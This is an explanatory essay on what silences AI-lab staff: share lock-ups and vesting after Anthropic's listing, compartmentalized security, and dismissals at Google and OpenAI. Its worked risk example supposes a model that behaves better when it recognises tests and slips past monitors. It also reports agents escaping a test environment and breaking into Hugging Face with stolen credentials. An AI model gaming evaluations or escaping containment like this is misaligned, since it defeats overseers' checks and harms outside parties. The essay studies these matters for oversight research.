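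A stock market listing ends the company's control over share sales gradually, because a lock-up agreement stops insiders from selling all their shares at once. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that current and former staff, along with directors and consultants but not the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Insiders and other holders can sell about 1.3 billion more in four batches between 15 December and 2 February, and the rest in stages over the following year. Once a former employee's shares leave the lock-up, she can sell them regardless of what she has said about Anthropic.

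Shares give Anthropic's staff little say in how the company is run. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters, while a separate class of stock for other employees carries votes only on limited matters.

The listing made these holdings very valuable on paper. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives $1.27 trillion, probably because it excludes shares that staff and others can still claim. *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) divides the value of the options and units among about 5,300 employees, for an average of $43.9 million each before tax and the small cost of exercising the options.

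Few employees are close to that average. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million, so a typical holding may be nearer $10 million than $44 million. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, cites the same firm's estimate that 598 employees other than the founders have at least $100 million.

The unvested part matters most to someone who fears dismissal. None of the restricted stock units in the calculation had vested when Anthropic listed. At the offer price, they were worth about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee. Some of the options may also have been unvested.

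### What speaking could cost

Company shares could keep an employee quiet in three ways. She may fear losing her unvested shares, or she may not want to lower the price of shares she already owns. Wanting her company to be safe may also lead her to believe that it is.

Suppose that Maria, the engineer with the faulty safety test, has $4 million in unvested shares, all of which she would lose if she were dismissed. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her company would dismiss her for warning the public. Her expected loss from speaking out is therefore 20 percent of $4 million, or $800,000. If half the shares had vested, the expected loss would be $400,000, and if all of them had, she would lose no shares by being dismissed.

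Now suppose she speaks with nine colleagues and the chance that the company dismisses someone stays the same. If the company picks its target at random, each of the ten faces a 2 percent chance of dismissal and an expected loss of $80,000. The company might also hesitate to punish any of them, because the other nine could leave in protest. However, ten engineers are more convincing than one, so their warning could do more damage to the share price. The table uses assumed price drops of 0.5 percent for one person's warning and 5 percent for a joint warning.

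| How Maria speaks | Her $4 million in shares | Expected loss from dismissal | Expected loss from a lower price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Unvested | $800,000 | $16,000 |
| Alone | Vested | $0 | $20,000 |
| With nine others | Unvested | $80,000 | $196,000 |
| With nine others | Vested | $0 | $200,000 |

If the other nine would publish without her, most of the fall in the share price would happen whether or not she signed. Worry about the price should therefore discourage people from organising a warning more than from joining one. Ordinary price movements may also be larger than any a single employee could cause. Anthropic's shares, for example, fell by about 9 percent on their second day of trading.

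Vesting gives Maria a reason to wait as well. If $500,000 of her shares vest every quarter, each quarter of delay reduces the expected cost of speaking alone by $100,000, and after two years it reaches zero. She can sincerely intend to speak later, but the company may release the model next month. And if it gives her new shares every year, she will always have unvested shares to lose.

Motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants, is harder to measure. Maria might look at an ambiguous test result and decide that it is probably fine, without noticing that she would have been stricter about a competitor's model. She would not be silent in the sense used here, because she would have no concern to withhold. An anonymous survey would record her as an employee without concerns, and a rule against retaliation would make no difference to her because she isn't afraid.

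Money can also lead people to speak. In November 2023, a pending share sale gave OpenAI staff a reason to sign the letter demanding Sam Altman's return, since they stood to lose millions of dollars if the company fell apart. Anyone who signed for the money despite doubts about Altman kept those doubts quiet while appearing to voice a concern.

### Shares, rewards and corporate fraud

Research on corporate fraud offers some evidence that shares discourage whistleblowing. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines stock options given to ordinary employees. Misreporting usually makes a company look more successful than it is, which raises its share price, so employees with options gain as long as nobody exposes it.

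According to CFO, companies that misreported their finances granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49 percent of their shares, compared with 1.62 percent at similar companies that did not misreport. Among the companies that misreported, those with no employee whistleblower had granted 2.44 percent, while those with one had granted only 1.37 percent. The grants fell by 32 percent once the misreporting stopped (Fortune, 2017). This timing suggests that some managers may have used options to keep staff loyal during the misreporting.

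Sloan (2016), in a discussion of the same study, called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. Companies choose how many options to grant, and a company under pressure to grow might both grant more of them and be more tempted to misreport, without trying to silence anyone. Frontier developers also have an innocent reason for generous grants, because they compete for a small number of researchers. An unsafe model leaves more room for motivated reasoning than false accounts do, because the accounts are already false, while the harm from the model may be uncertain and lie in the future.

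Owning shares might even encourage people to report problems. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* notes that shareholders benefit in the long run if someone stops a fraud before it grows, which should make executives with shares more willing to report one. It also cites a finding that unrestricted stock, which its owner is free to sell, reduces whistleblowing. The effect may depend on how long people have to hold their shares. An Anthropic employee who can't sell for a year would suffer if a hidden fault caused a scandal in the meantime, so she has a financial reason to get it fixed. But she would gain most from a quiet repair inside the company, and a public warning could cost her money.

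Fraud cases also show how exposing wrongdoing can affect a career. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases, more than any other group, while the SEC exposed 6.6 percent, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago Researcher Finds Whistleblowers Are Best Detectors of Fraud* (2010).

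ProMarket's *Does Whistleblowing Work* quotes the finding that in 82 percent of cases the whistleblower lost the job, quit under pressure or was given significantly different duties. Many whistleblowers said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town.

If Maria faced an 82 percent chance of losing her job, the expected cost of speaking out alone would be $3.28 million. That estimate is too high, because the 82 percent includes employees whose duties changed but who kept their jobs, and in that case she would keep her shares. The study also covers only frauds that became public, so it would miss an employee who persuaded her manager to correct the accounts. Even so, 20 percent could be optimistic for an open accusation against one's own employer.

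The same research suggests that money can encourage people to speak up. US law rewards people who expose fraud against the government, and in a 2007 version of the paper, Dyck and colleagues found that these incentives helped expose frauds without increasing frivolous suits. Rewards may also deter wrongdoing. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee found that the whistleblower provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform, reduced the likelihood of corporate fraud by 12 to 22 percent.

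A reward would have to be very large to persuade AI staff to speak up. Maria would need a 10 percent chance of $8 million to offset an expected loss of $800,000. Fraud against the government often ends in a large payment that can fund the reward, but a company that releases a dangerous model may have broken no law and owe nothing.

### Wealth that frees people to speak

Money that an employee has already secured can instead make it easier for her to speak, because she can afford to leave. Losing her unvested shares would take 80 percent of Maria's wealth if she had $1 million besides them, but about 12 percent if she had $30 million. By June 2026 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion, by the count in Wilson (2026), *AI liquidity*, so many could probably live for years without a salary. The listing may have increased both the number who can afford to speak and the amount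 they would lose by doing so.

The prospect of losing unvested equity did not stop Jacob Coxon from leaving Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. He resigned after four months. His first equity would have vested at six months, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. Kanchwala reports his comment that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company.

Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. That may have made it easier to give up his Anthropic shares. It also gave him a reason to protect OpenAI's value, yet he criticised both companies. One can't tell how much he risked without knowing how much he owned. The case shows that large sums don't silence everyone, but colleagues who weighed the same choice and stayed would have left no record of it.

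Kanchwala notes that other researchers who quit over safety, especially at Google, had usually worked at their companies for years and already had vested equity. Their wealth may have freed them to speak, or they may have been worried for some time and waited until leaving would cost them less. In the second case, money may have delayed their warnings past the point where they were most useful. Some people do speak while they still have a stake, however. Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press report *‘Gambling with our lives’*, writes that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon about ten weeks before the listing.

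Employees who plan to donate their equity may still have a conflict of interest. Fore reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give 80 percent of their equity to philanthropy. An employee with similar plans might not mind losing money herself, but could still feel that a warning that lowered the share price would take money from a good cause.

### Silenced staff or optimistic staff

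If employees with large shareholdings rarely criticise their company, their financial stake may not be the reason. People who trust a company are more likely to accept its shares as pay and to stay for years, while those who consider it reckless may turn down the job. The remaining staff would then have large shareholdings and few criticisms, even if no one had held back a concern.

Staff behaviour in an Anthropic share sale earlier in 2026 fits this explanation. Staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, and 金融界 suggests that some expected a better price after the listing. Those people were not necessarily optimistic about safety, since someone can expect powerful models to make a company worth trillions of dollars and also fear the models because they are so powerful.

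An anonymous survey could help separate the explanations if it asked employees how worried they were, whether they had told anyone who could act, and roughly how much equity they held. If people stay silent because of money, those with large unvested holdings should be about as worried as their colleagues but less likely to have said so. If optimists simply stay longer, the large holders should have been less worried from the start. Motivated reasoning would also make large holders less worried, so to tell it apart from optimism, researchers would have to survey the same people again as their holdings grew. If a person's worry fell as her holdings grew, that would suggest motivated reasoning, although she might also have learned something reassuring about the models.

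Another comparison is between employees whose wealth differs by luck. Anthropic's outstanding options cost an average of $2.91 to exercise, for shares worth $83 each at the listing, so two engineers hired for the same job a year apart could own very different fortunes. If the richer one says less about equally serious worries, her character is a less likely explanation than it would be if the two had chosen different jobs. Early recruits may still differ from later ones, for instance by believing more strongly in the company's mission.

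The most direct test would compare how often employees raise concerns before and after they gain control of their money. If fear of forfeiture keeps them quiet, more of them should raise concerns soon after a large part of their equity vests. If they are protecting the share price, criticism should increase after they have had a chance to sell. If selection explains the silence, there should be no jump at either point, because the employees are the same people before and after. Anthropic's lock-up has several release dates, all fixed in advance, so a rise in criticism after each one would be hard to attribute to a single scandal or model launch.

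## Secrecy inside the company and staff who cannot compare concerns

Employees can warn only about what they know, even if they have sold their shares and do not fear dismissal. Compartmentalization limits each employee to the information their task requires. It can leave someone who is worried about a model with one piece of the evidence and no permitted way to ask colleagues for the rest.

### How OpenAI separates its projects

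In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the company used a system called tenting, which let only approved team members see a project's information. For key projects such as the o1 model, tenting closed off code, data and conversations between teams. The Decoder adds that o1 was code-named Strawberry, and that the people building it could discuss it only with colleagues who also had clearance. OpenAI also installed fingerprint scanners at sensitive labs, disconnected some systems from outside networks, and blocked unapproved internet access from internal systems.

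"You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, though OpenAI later gave more people access to the specific information they needed. SiliconANGLE lists slower development and harder collaboration between teams as drawbacks, but does not mention any safety warning that got lost, so the effect on safety concerns has to be inferred from how the tents work.

### Security levels

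Tenting resembles some of the measures that researchers at RAND, an American research organization, have since described. Their first report, published in 2024, covered how to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It describes 38 kinds of attack and five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND advised developers to give fewer people access to the weights and to set up programs against insider threats. Weights are files, so a company can keep them on a few guarded servers without greatly restricting what colleagues say to each other.

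Training techniques are harder to guard because someone can give one away in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the five levels to such techniques and made compartmentalization the main defence.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Separation between teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None; any employee who can log in can read any team's research |
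| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled insiders | Compartments with code words, access lists, their own confidentiality agreements and monitoring |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Separate buildings; nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments |

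The levels describe what protection would take and not what any company does. OpenAI's tents look most like level 3.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's training method depends on that data. With no compartments, a colleague posts the whole method in a chat channel. At level 2, she asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader for a summary. At level 3, a cleared researcher writes a summary without the secret details, and the monitoring system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At level 5, she does not know who works in the other compartment.

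Dr. Chen gets an answer every time because she needs it for her job. A researcher who is merely uneasy about another team's model has no such need, so the rules would not entitle her to an answer. From level 2 upwards, the framework protects whistleblowers who report security concerns, such as a colleague abusing his access, but an unsafe model is not obviously a security concern. The report lists one of the 20 experts who advised on the framework under AI safety, and the drawbacks they argued over were to do with productivity, collaboration and company culture.

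### Three tolerable findings

Suppose a company uses a new model for a million tasks a month. According to its official figures, the model attempts something harmful in one task in a million, an automatic monitor misses 1 percent of attempts, and human reviewers miss 10 percent of what the monitor lets through. A harmful action should then succeed about once every 83 years. The company has decided it can accept one every five years.

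Three teams in separate compartments each find a fault. The testing team learns that the model often recognises tests and behaves better in them, so the true rate of attempts may be ten times higher. The monitoring team learns that its monitor misses 10 percent of attempts. The engineering team has stopped human review because it was slowing everyone down. Each team recalculates the risk using what it knows about its own work and the official figures for everything else.

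| Who calculates | Attempts per month | Monitor misses | Reviewers miss | Harmful actions that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company, officially | 1 | 1% | 10% | One in 83 years |
| Testing team | 10 | 1% | 10% | One in 8 years |
| Monitoring team | 1 | 10% | 10% | One in 8 years |
| Engineering team | 1 | 1% | 100% | One in 8 years |
| Someone who knows all three findings | 10 | 10% | 100% | One a month |

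Each team finds a risk within the company's limit, but the true risk is about 60 times that limit. Nobody is withholding a serious concern. Each team may have reported its finding to a manager, who checked the arithmetic and agreed. An anonymous survey would record three mildly concerned teams.

A company without compartments could make the same mistake if nobody read all three reports. But an engineer there who had doubts about dropping human review could look up how well the monitor was working.

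### Asking colleagues

Maria, the engineer in the earlier examples, works on the monitor and suspects that the model attempts more harm than the tests suggest. To find out, she would have to ask the testing team and explain why, which would mean revealing her own result. Under level 3 rules, that could break the confidentiality agreement for her compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also want monitoring systems to flag anyone who requests material from several compartments, since a spy would do that, but an employee trying to find out whether other teams had seen the same fault would do it too. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, may make her even more cautious.

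Access lists can exclude safety staff too. A safety researcher who doesn't know a model exists can't ask to test it, and one who joins the project a week before release has little time to change anything. A company can avoid both problems by putting safety staff on every list from the start, which is easier when a single team handles the most serious risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI says it has not disbanded the team. If the report is right, several teams would now need the access that one team used to need.

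Secrecy between teams keeps Maria from knowing what the testing team thinks, but she doesn't yet have a false belief about their views, as she would in pluralistic ignorance. She would form one if she took the team's silence as a sign that its results are good, and an employee who never hears the other teams talk could easily make that mistake.

Secrecy may also make an individual more likely to report a fault, because it weakens the bystander effect. In a compartment of five people, Maria knows that few others could report what she has seen. But her report would probably go to a manager in the same compartment, who has not seen the other two findings either.

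Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced in May 2024 that she had left OpenAI. In a post quoted by Business Insider, she wrote that tech companies can disempower people who try to hold them accountable if the companies "sow division among those raising concerns or challenging their power". Fortune (2024) read this as suggesting that OpenAI was dividing its own ethics, safety and governance teams. But Krueger was writing about tech companies in general, and about division rather than secrecy. She also wrote that people should not misread such concerns as "narrow, speculative, or disconnected". When teams cannot see each other's work, related findings can look disconnected even if no executive wants to divide the staff.

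Secrecy has not kept all concern from spreading. The sources who spoke to Mills knew about debates over unreleased models, though strict compartments should have hidden those debates from them. People can express a general worry, such as the fear that new models are hard to contain, without giving away secrets, so it spreads more easily than a detail such as the miss rate of a particular monitor.

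### The case for secrecy

A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would have what RAND calls the "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The thief could immediately run the model and retrain it without the developer's monitoring. A stolen technique is no use without chips and engineers, but a rival that has both could apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Stolen techniques could therefore save a rival years of work. Theft also matters for safety because a cautious company that loses its lead to a careless one may lose the time it meant to spend on testing.

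Some knowledge is dangerous in itself. A small group could make a freely available model more capable of harm, because techniques for improving a finished model can be inexpensive. If a safety researcher discovered a way to make a model help with a biological weapon, few people would want her to announce it to the whole company.

Some employees have complained that security was too weak. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff were raising concerns inside the company before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They may not have wanted information restricted to small groups ("tents"), but dismissing their concerns would also have meant ignoring employee voice.

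Compartments help more against leaks by staff than against outsiders copying a model's answers. OpenAI tightened its controls faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI accused it of training on ChatGPT's answers. Compartments would not prevent that, since anyone can collect answers from a public product. The experts consulted for the 2026 framework, however, worried most about human spying and careless talk. Suppose that each person who knows a technique has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. If 500 people know it, the chance of a leak that year is about 39 percent. If 50 know it, the chance is about 5 percent.

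### Letting someone see every project

Companies could keep most of this protection and still let somebody combine the findings, for example by clearing a few safety reviewers for every project. Adding three reviewers to the 50 people who know the technique would raise the yearly chance of a leak only from 4.9 to 5.2 percent. The greater danger is that each reviewer would know about every project, making her a spy's best target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want no single insider to have access to all of a company's techniques at level 4, and at level 5 they forbid staff in the most sensitive compartments to work in any other.

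However, reviewers could see test results, incidents and staff concerns without learning the techniques used to build the model. The company could share all three findings in the example this way. It might have to restrict a few others, such as a method for getting dangerous help from a model, to one or two people.

A register of concerns would provide some of the same benefits with less access. Employees would record what they had found and which other safeguards they were counting on, and safety staff could search the entries. The monitoring team would write that the fault it had found was tolerable because people still reviewed the model's changes. Safety staff searching for human review would then find the engineering team's report that the reviews had stopped. This could work even though none of the three teams was very worried.

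The register would also be a list of the company's weakest safeguards, so it would need strong protection. Employees might leave things out if they feared that managers could identify them, and an anonymous channel could partly solve this. A more private version would keep each entry sealed until another employee reported something similar, then put the two in touch. That would help two people who had seen the same fault, but it would not connect the three teams in the example, because their findings look nothing alike.

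A company could run a register without announcing it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer has one. OpenAI has publicly adopted a limited form of the cleared reviewer, using outsiders. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

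Their access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks, its staff have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected safety tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the program as a voluntary step by OpenAI.

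Even so, one of these groups might notice a problem like the one in the example. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining training, safety tests, internal use and whether harmful reasoning can be detected. Those subjects cover much of what the testing, monitoring and engineering teams know separately. METR's first assessment, by contrast, covers a single large training run.

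The assessors' job is to examine models, not to collect employees' worries, but they will talk to the researchers and engineers who do the work. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

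## Dismissals and their effect on those who remain

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, and what other employees concluded from this may affect whether they talk frankly to these assessors. Everyone who hears of a dismissal has to work out what the person did wrong and whether they do the same thing themselves. If the answer makes them speak less, the dismissal has had a chilling effect, even if it was fair.

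### How staff infer a rule from one case

Suppose Maria, the engineer with the faulty safety test, thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her company punishes dissent. The company then dismisses an outspoken colleague and says he mishandled confidential information. She guesses that a case like this would occur in 30 percent of years at a company that punishes dissent, and in 5 percent at a tolerant one, because critics sometimes do break rules. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, she should now raise her estimate to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.045), or 40 percent. A second such case would raise it to 80 percent.

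After one case, Maria still thinks the company is probably tolerant, but a 40 percent chance that it isn't may be enough to keep her quiet if she has millions of dollars in unvested shares. Her estimate would barely change if the company showed staff that the man had broken a rule they all knew, because a tolerant company would have dismissed him too. But companies often have reasons to withhold the evidence. It may contain the secret he mishandled, and publishing it could invade his privacy or invite a lawsuit.

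Staff also see a skewed sample of cases, because news of a dismissal spreads through a company in hours, while few people hear about a concern that a manager quietly acted on.

An unclear rule can deter more speech than a clear one, even if the company punishes exactly the same conduct. Suppose an employee, Maria, could have ten kinds of conversation with an outside evaluator, ranked from least to most sensitive, and the company punishes only the top three. If she knows this, she can have the other seven. If she knows only that someone was fired for talking to an evaluator, she might think the forbidden range is equally likely to start at any of the ten. The chance that a conversation is forbidden is then 10 percent for the least sensitive kind, 20 percent for the next, and so on. If she accepts a risk of at most 20 percent, she gives up five kinds of conversation that the company allows.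 A reckless colleague who accepts 80 percent would have one of the kinds the company wanted to prevent, so the vague rule may also protect secrets less well. But a clear rule helps only if it permits enough, since a clear ban on all contact would forbid all ten kinds.

Researchers can't dismiss people at random to see how their colleagues react, so most evidence on witnessed retaliation is indirect. For *The Chilling Effect*, the sociologist Joanna Kempner (2008) surveyed 82 scientists after critics publicly attacked their grants from the US National Institutes of Health as a waste of taxpayers' money. The agency defended every grant and withdrew none. Even so, about half of the scientists said they now left controversial words out of their applications, and a quarter had dropped entire topics. About 10 percent said the attack had made them more committed to their research. These scientists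 were targets rather than witnesses, but their answers suggest that people may censor themselves even when a threat isn't carried out.

People do not reliably do what they say they would after seeing a colleague punished. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 26 samples totaling 18,781 people and found that features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to the intention to blow the whistle than to actual whistleblowing. A survey taken just after a dismissal could therefore exaggerate how much staff will later hold back.

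### Google's Ethical AI team, 2020 to 2022

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social harms of AI. In 2020 they and two researchers from the University of Washington, among others, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper warning that large language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from the web pages they are trained on, and write so fluently that readers may credit them with understanding. Google was building such models and already used one in its search engine. Its managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees.

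Gebru asked who had objected to the paper and why, and wrote that she would agree a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. In December 2020 Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and cited an email to a group of colleagues in which she had criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities. Gebru says that Google fired her, but Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned. He also said that the authors had sent the paper for review one day before its deadline, when the rule was two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to AIWI, which has collected cases of AI insiders who spoke up, Gebru had her manager's approval before executives blocked the paper.

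Some of Gebru's colleagues disputed that Google normally enforced its two-week rule. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If he was right, staff could not tell from the written rule which papers would get them into trouble. They had to judge from Gebru's case, and could reasonably guess that a paper's subject mattered more than when it was submitted.

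Many of those who remained spoke out. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter protesting against her treatment, as did more than 4,300 academics and other supporters. The employees who signed were only about 2 percent of the more than 130,000 people who worked for Google's parent company at the time, though most of its staff worked far from AI research and some surely sided with Dean. AIWI says the case also led to a formal inquiry from the US Congress. Within days, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff and acknowledged that the departure had led some of them to question their place at the company. He had little reason to invent such doubts, but employees could have them without falling silent.

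Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review in 2020 that required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as the analysis of faces or emotions. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. A manager told one paper's authors to take great care to strike a positive tone. Four researchers, including Mitchell, said they believed the company was starting to interfere with important studies of possible harms.

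Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Axios had reported that she used a script to search her messages for examples of Google mistreating Gebru. Both accounts could be true, because someone gathering evidence for a colleague can also break security rules. The reason for the dismissal may not have mattered much to the rest of the team. Within three months both of its leaders had gone, and each had criticised the company, publicly or privately, shortly before.

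Some colleagues left in response. David Baker, an engineering director who had been at Google for 16 years, resigned over Gebru's exit. Samy Bengio, the research manager who had supervised Gebru and defended her, resigned in April 2021. Alex Hanna, a member of Gebru's team, resigned in early 2022. Resignations like these can make a workforce quieter without frightening anyone, because they remove the people most likely to object.

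Google also changed its procedures. It put responsible AI research under a new leader, Marian Croak, and promised to handle sensitive departures differently. According to Reuters, managers said at a staff meeting in February 2021 that they would revise the review of research papers by July. AIWI credits Gebru's case with contributing to Google's responsible AI unit. It found some change of this kind in all six cases it studied in which the whistleblower was named. But it chose the six from more than 70, and cases in which nothing changed may have attracted less notice.

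The evidence that Google restricted individual papers is fairly strong, since Reuters had internal correspondence and researchers willing to confirm it. But the review began before Gebru left, so her exit can't have caused it. There is much less evidence that her exit and Mitchell's made other researchers censor themselves. The protest was loud and mostly open, and *Stochastic Parrots* appeared in March 2021. However, a paper that a Google researcher decided not to start would have left no trace, so someone would have had to ask the researchers about it, as Kempner asked the grant holders. Google's later dismissals of staff who protested against a government contract are a poor substitute for such evidence, because they concern what the company sold, not what its researchers could publish.

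### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner worked on the safety team, where Izmailov had also spent time. It was unclear what either had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI had given him an official warning for sharing a memo with the board after a serious security incident. In the memo, he warned that the company was poorly protected against foreign spies. He also said the alleged leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing the sensitive parts, and that this was normal at OpenAI at the time. The company denied that his concerns, including those he took to the board, had led to his dismissal.

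This dismissal seems to have frightened people but also led some to speak out. It helped prompt the Right to Warn letter two months later, though the signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

OpenAI dismissed the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026, after she objected to a product launch. The product was sexual content in ChatGPT, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason for the dismissal, which Beiermeister disputes. An employee reasoning like Maria would have revised her estimate after Aschenbrenner's dismissal and again after Beiermeister's, even if she thought the company was probably right both times.

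### The three researchers of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate an incident in July. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. He and Balesni also worked on monitorability, which is how well people can detect bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

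When the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a spokesperson's comment that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken.

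Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and an advisory council. In it, they addressed the company's reasons and the rumours they had heard. Wang and Korbak added details in separate posts.

| Matter in dispute | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|
| Korbak's communication with METR | Talking to METR was his job. OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood. |
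| Balesni's contact with people outside OpenAI | He was working on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable, and understood that senior people supported it. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. |
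| A leak to The Information about a less monitorable model design | They were not the source and do not know who was. The article damaged their own work. |
| A memo meant for the board, which rumour said they had shared | OpenAI never raised this with them, and they believe it rests on a mistaken assumption. |
| The leak of the dismissals to the press | It did not come from them. |

Korbak says OpenAI told him in a meeting, but not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was his communication with METR. He says a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI has not given that reason publicly. Wang says the company's reason for dismissing her was the executive's email. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

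OpenAI responded the next day that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas, but stood by its decision and said it did not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. An internal memo attributed to a research leader made the same denial.

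OpenAI may have evidence that the three did not mention or did not know it had. If that evidence is sensitive, OpenAI may have good reason to withhold it. By 11 October, Bot Mutiny had found no report of an outside review of either account.

For the colleagues who remain, the most important disagreement is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says the three violated clear policies, while the letter describes policies that the company was developing "in real time" during an unprecedented investigation. Employees can judge this better than the public because they can read the policies and ask whether they would have known that Korbak's conduct was forbidden. If they would have known, they have learned little from the dismissals. But if they had been talking to evaluators in the same way, they can no longer tell which conversations are safe. Aschenbrenner, like Balesni, says he removed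 sensitive details from a document before sharing it outside the company, and that this was normal practice. If both are right, OpenAI's rule on such sharing was no clearer to its staff in 2026 than it had been in 2024.

Employees also have to guess which of the three's activities put their jobs at risk. Bot Mutiny, citing CNBC, reports that all three had posted in September in favour of slowing AI development or about safety. But according to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July statement on pacing, so support for pacing alone can't explain why the company dismissed these three. Their handling of information or their contact with outsiders would separate them from most of the 394. A colleague who works with METR every week might therefore feel less safe than one who signed the statement but never deals with evaluators.

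### Whether colleagues are now afraid

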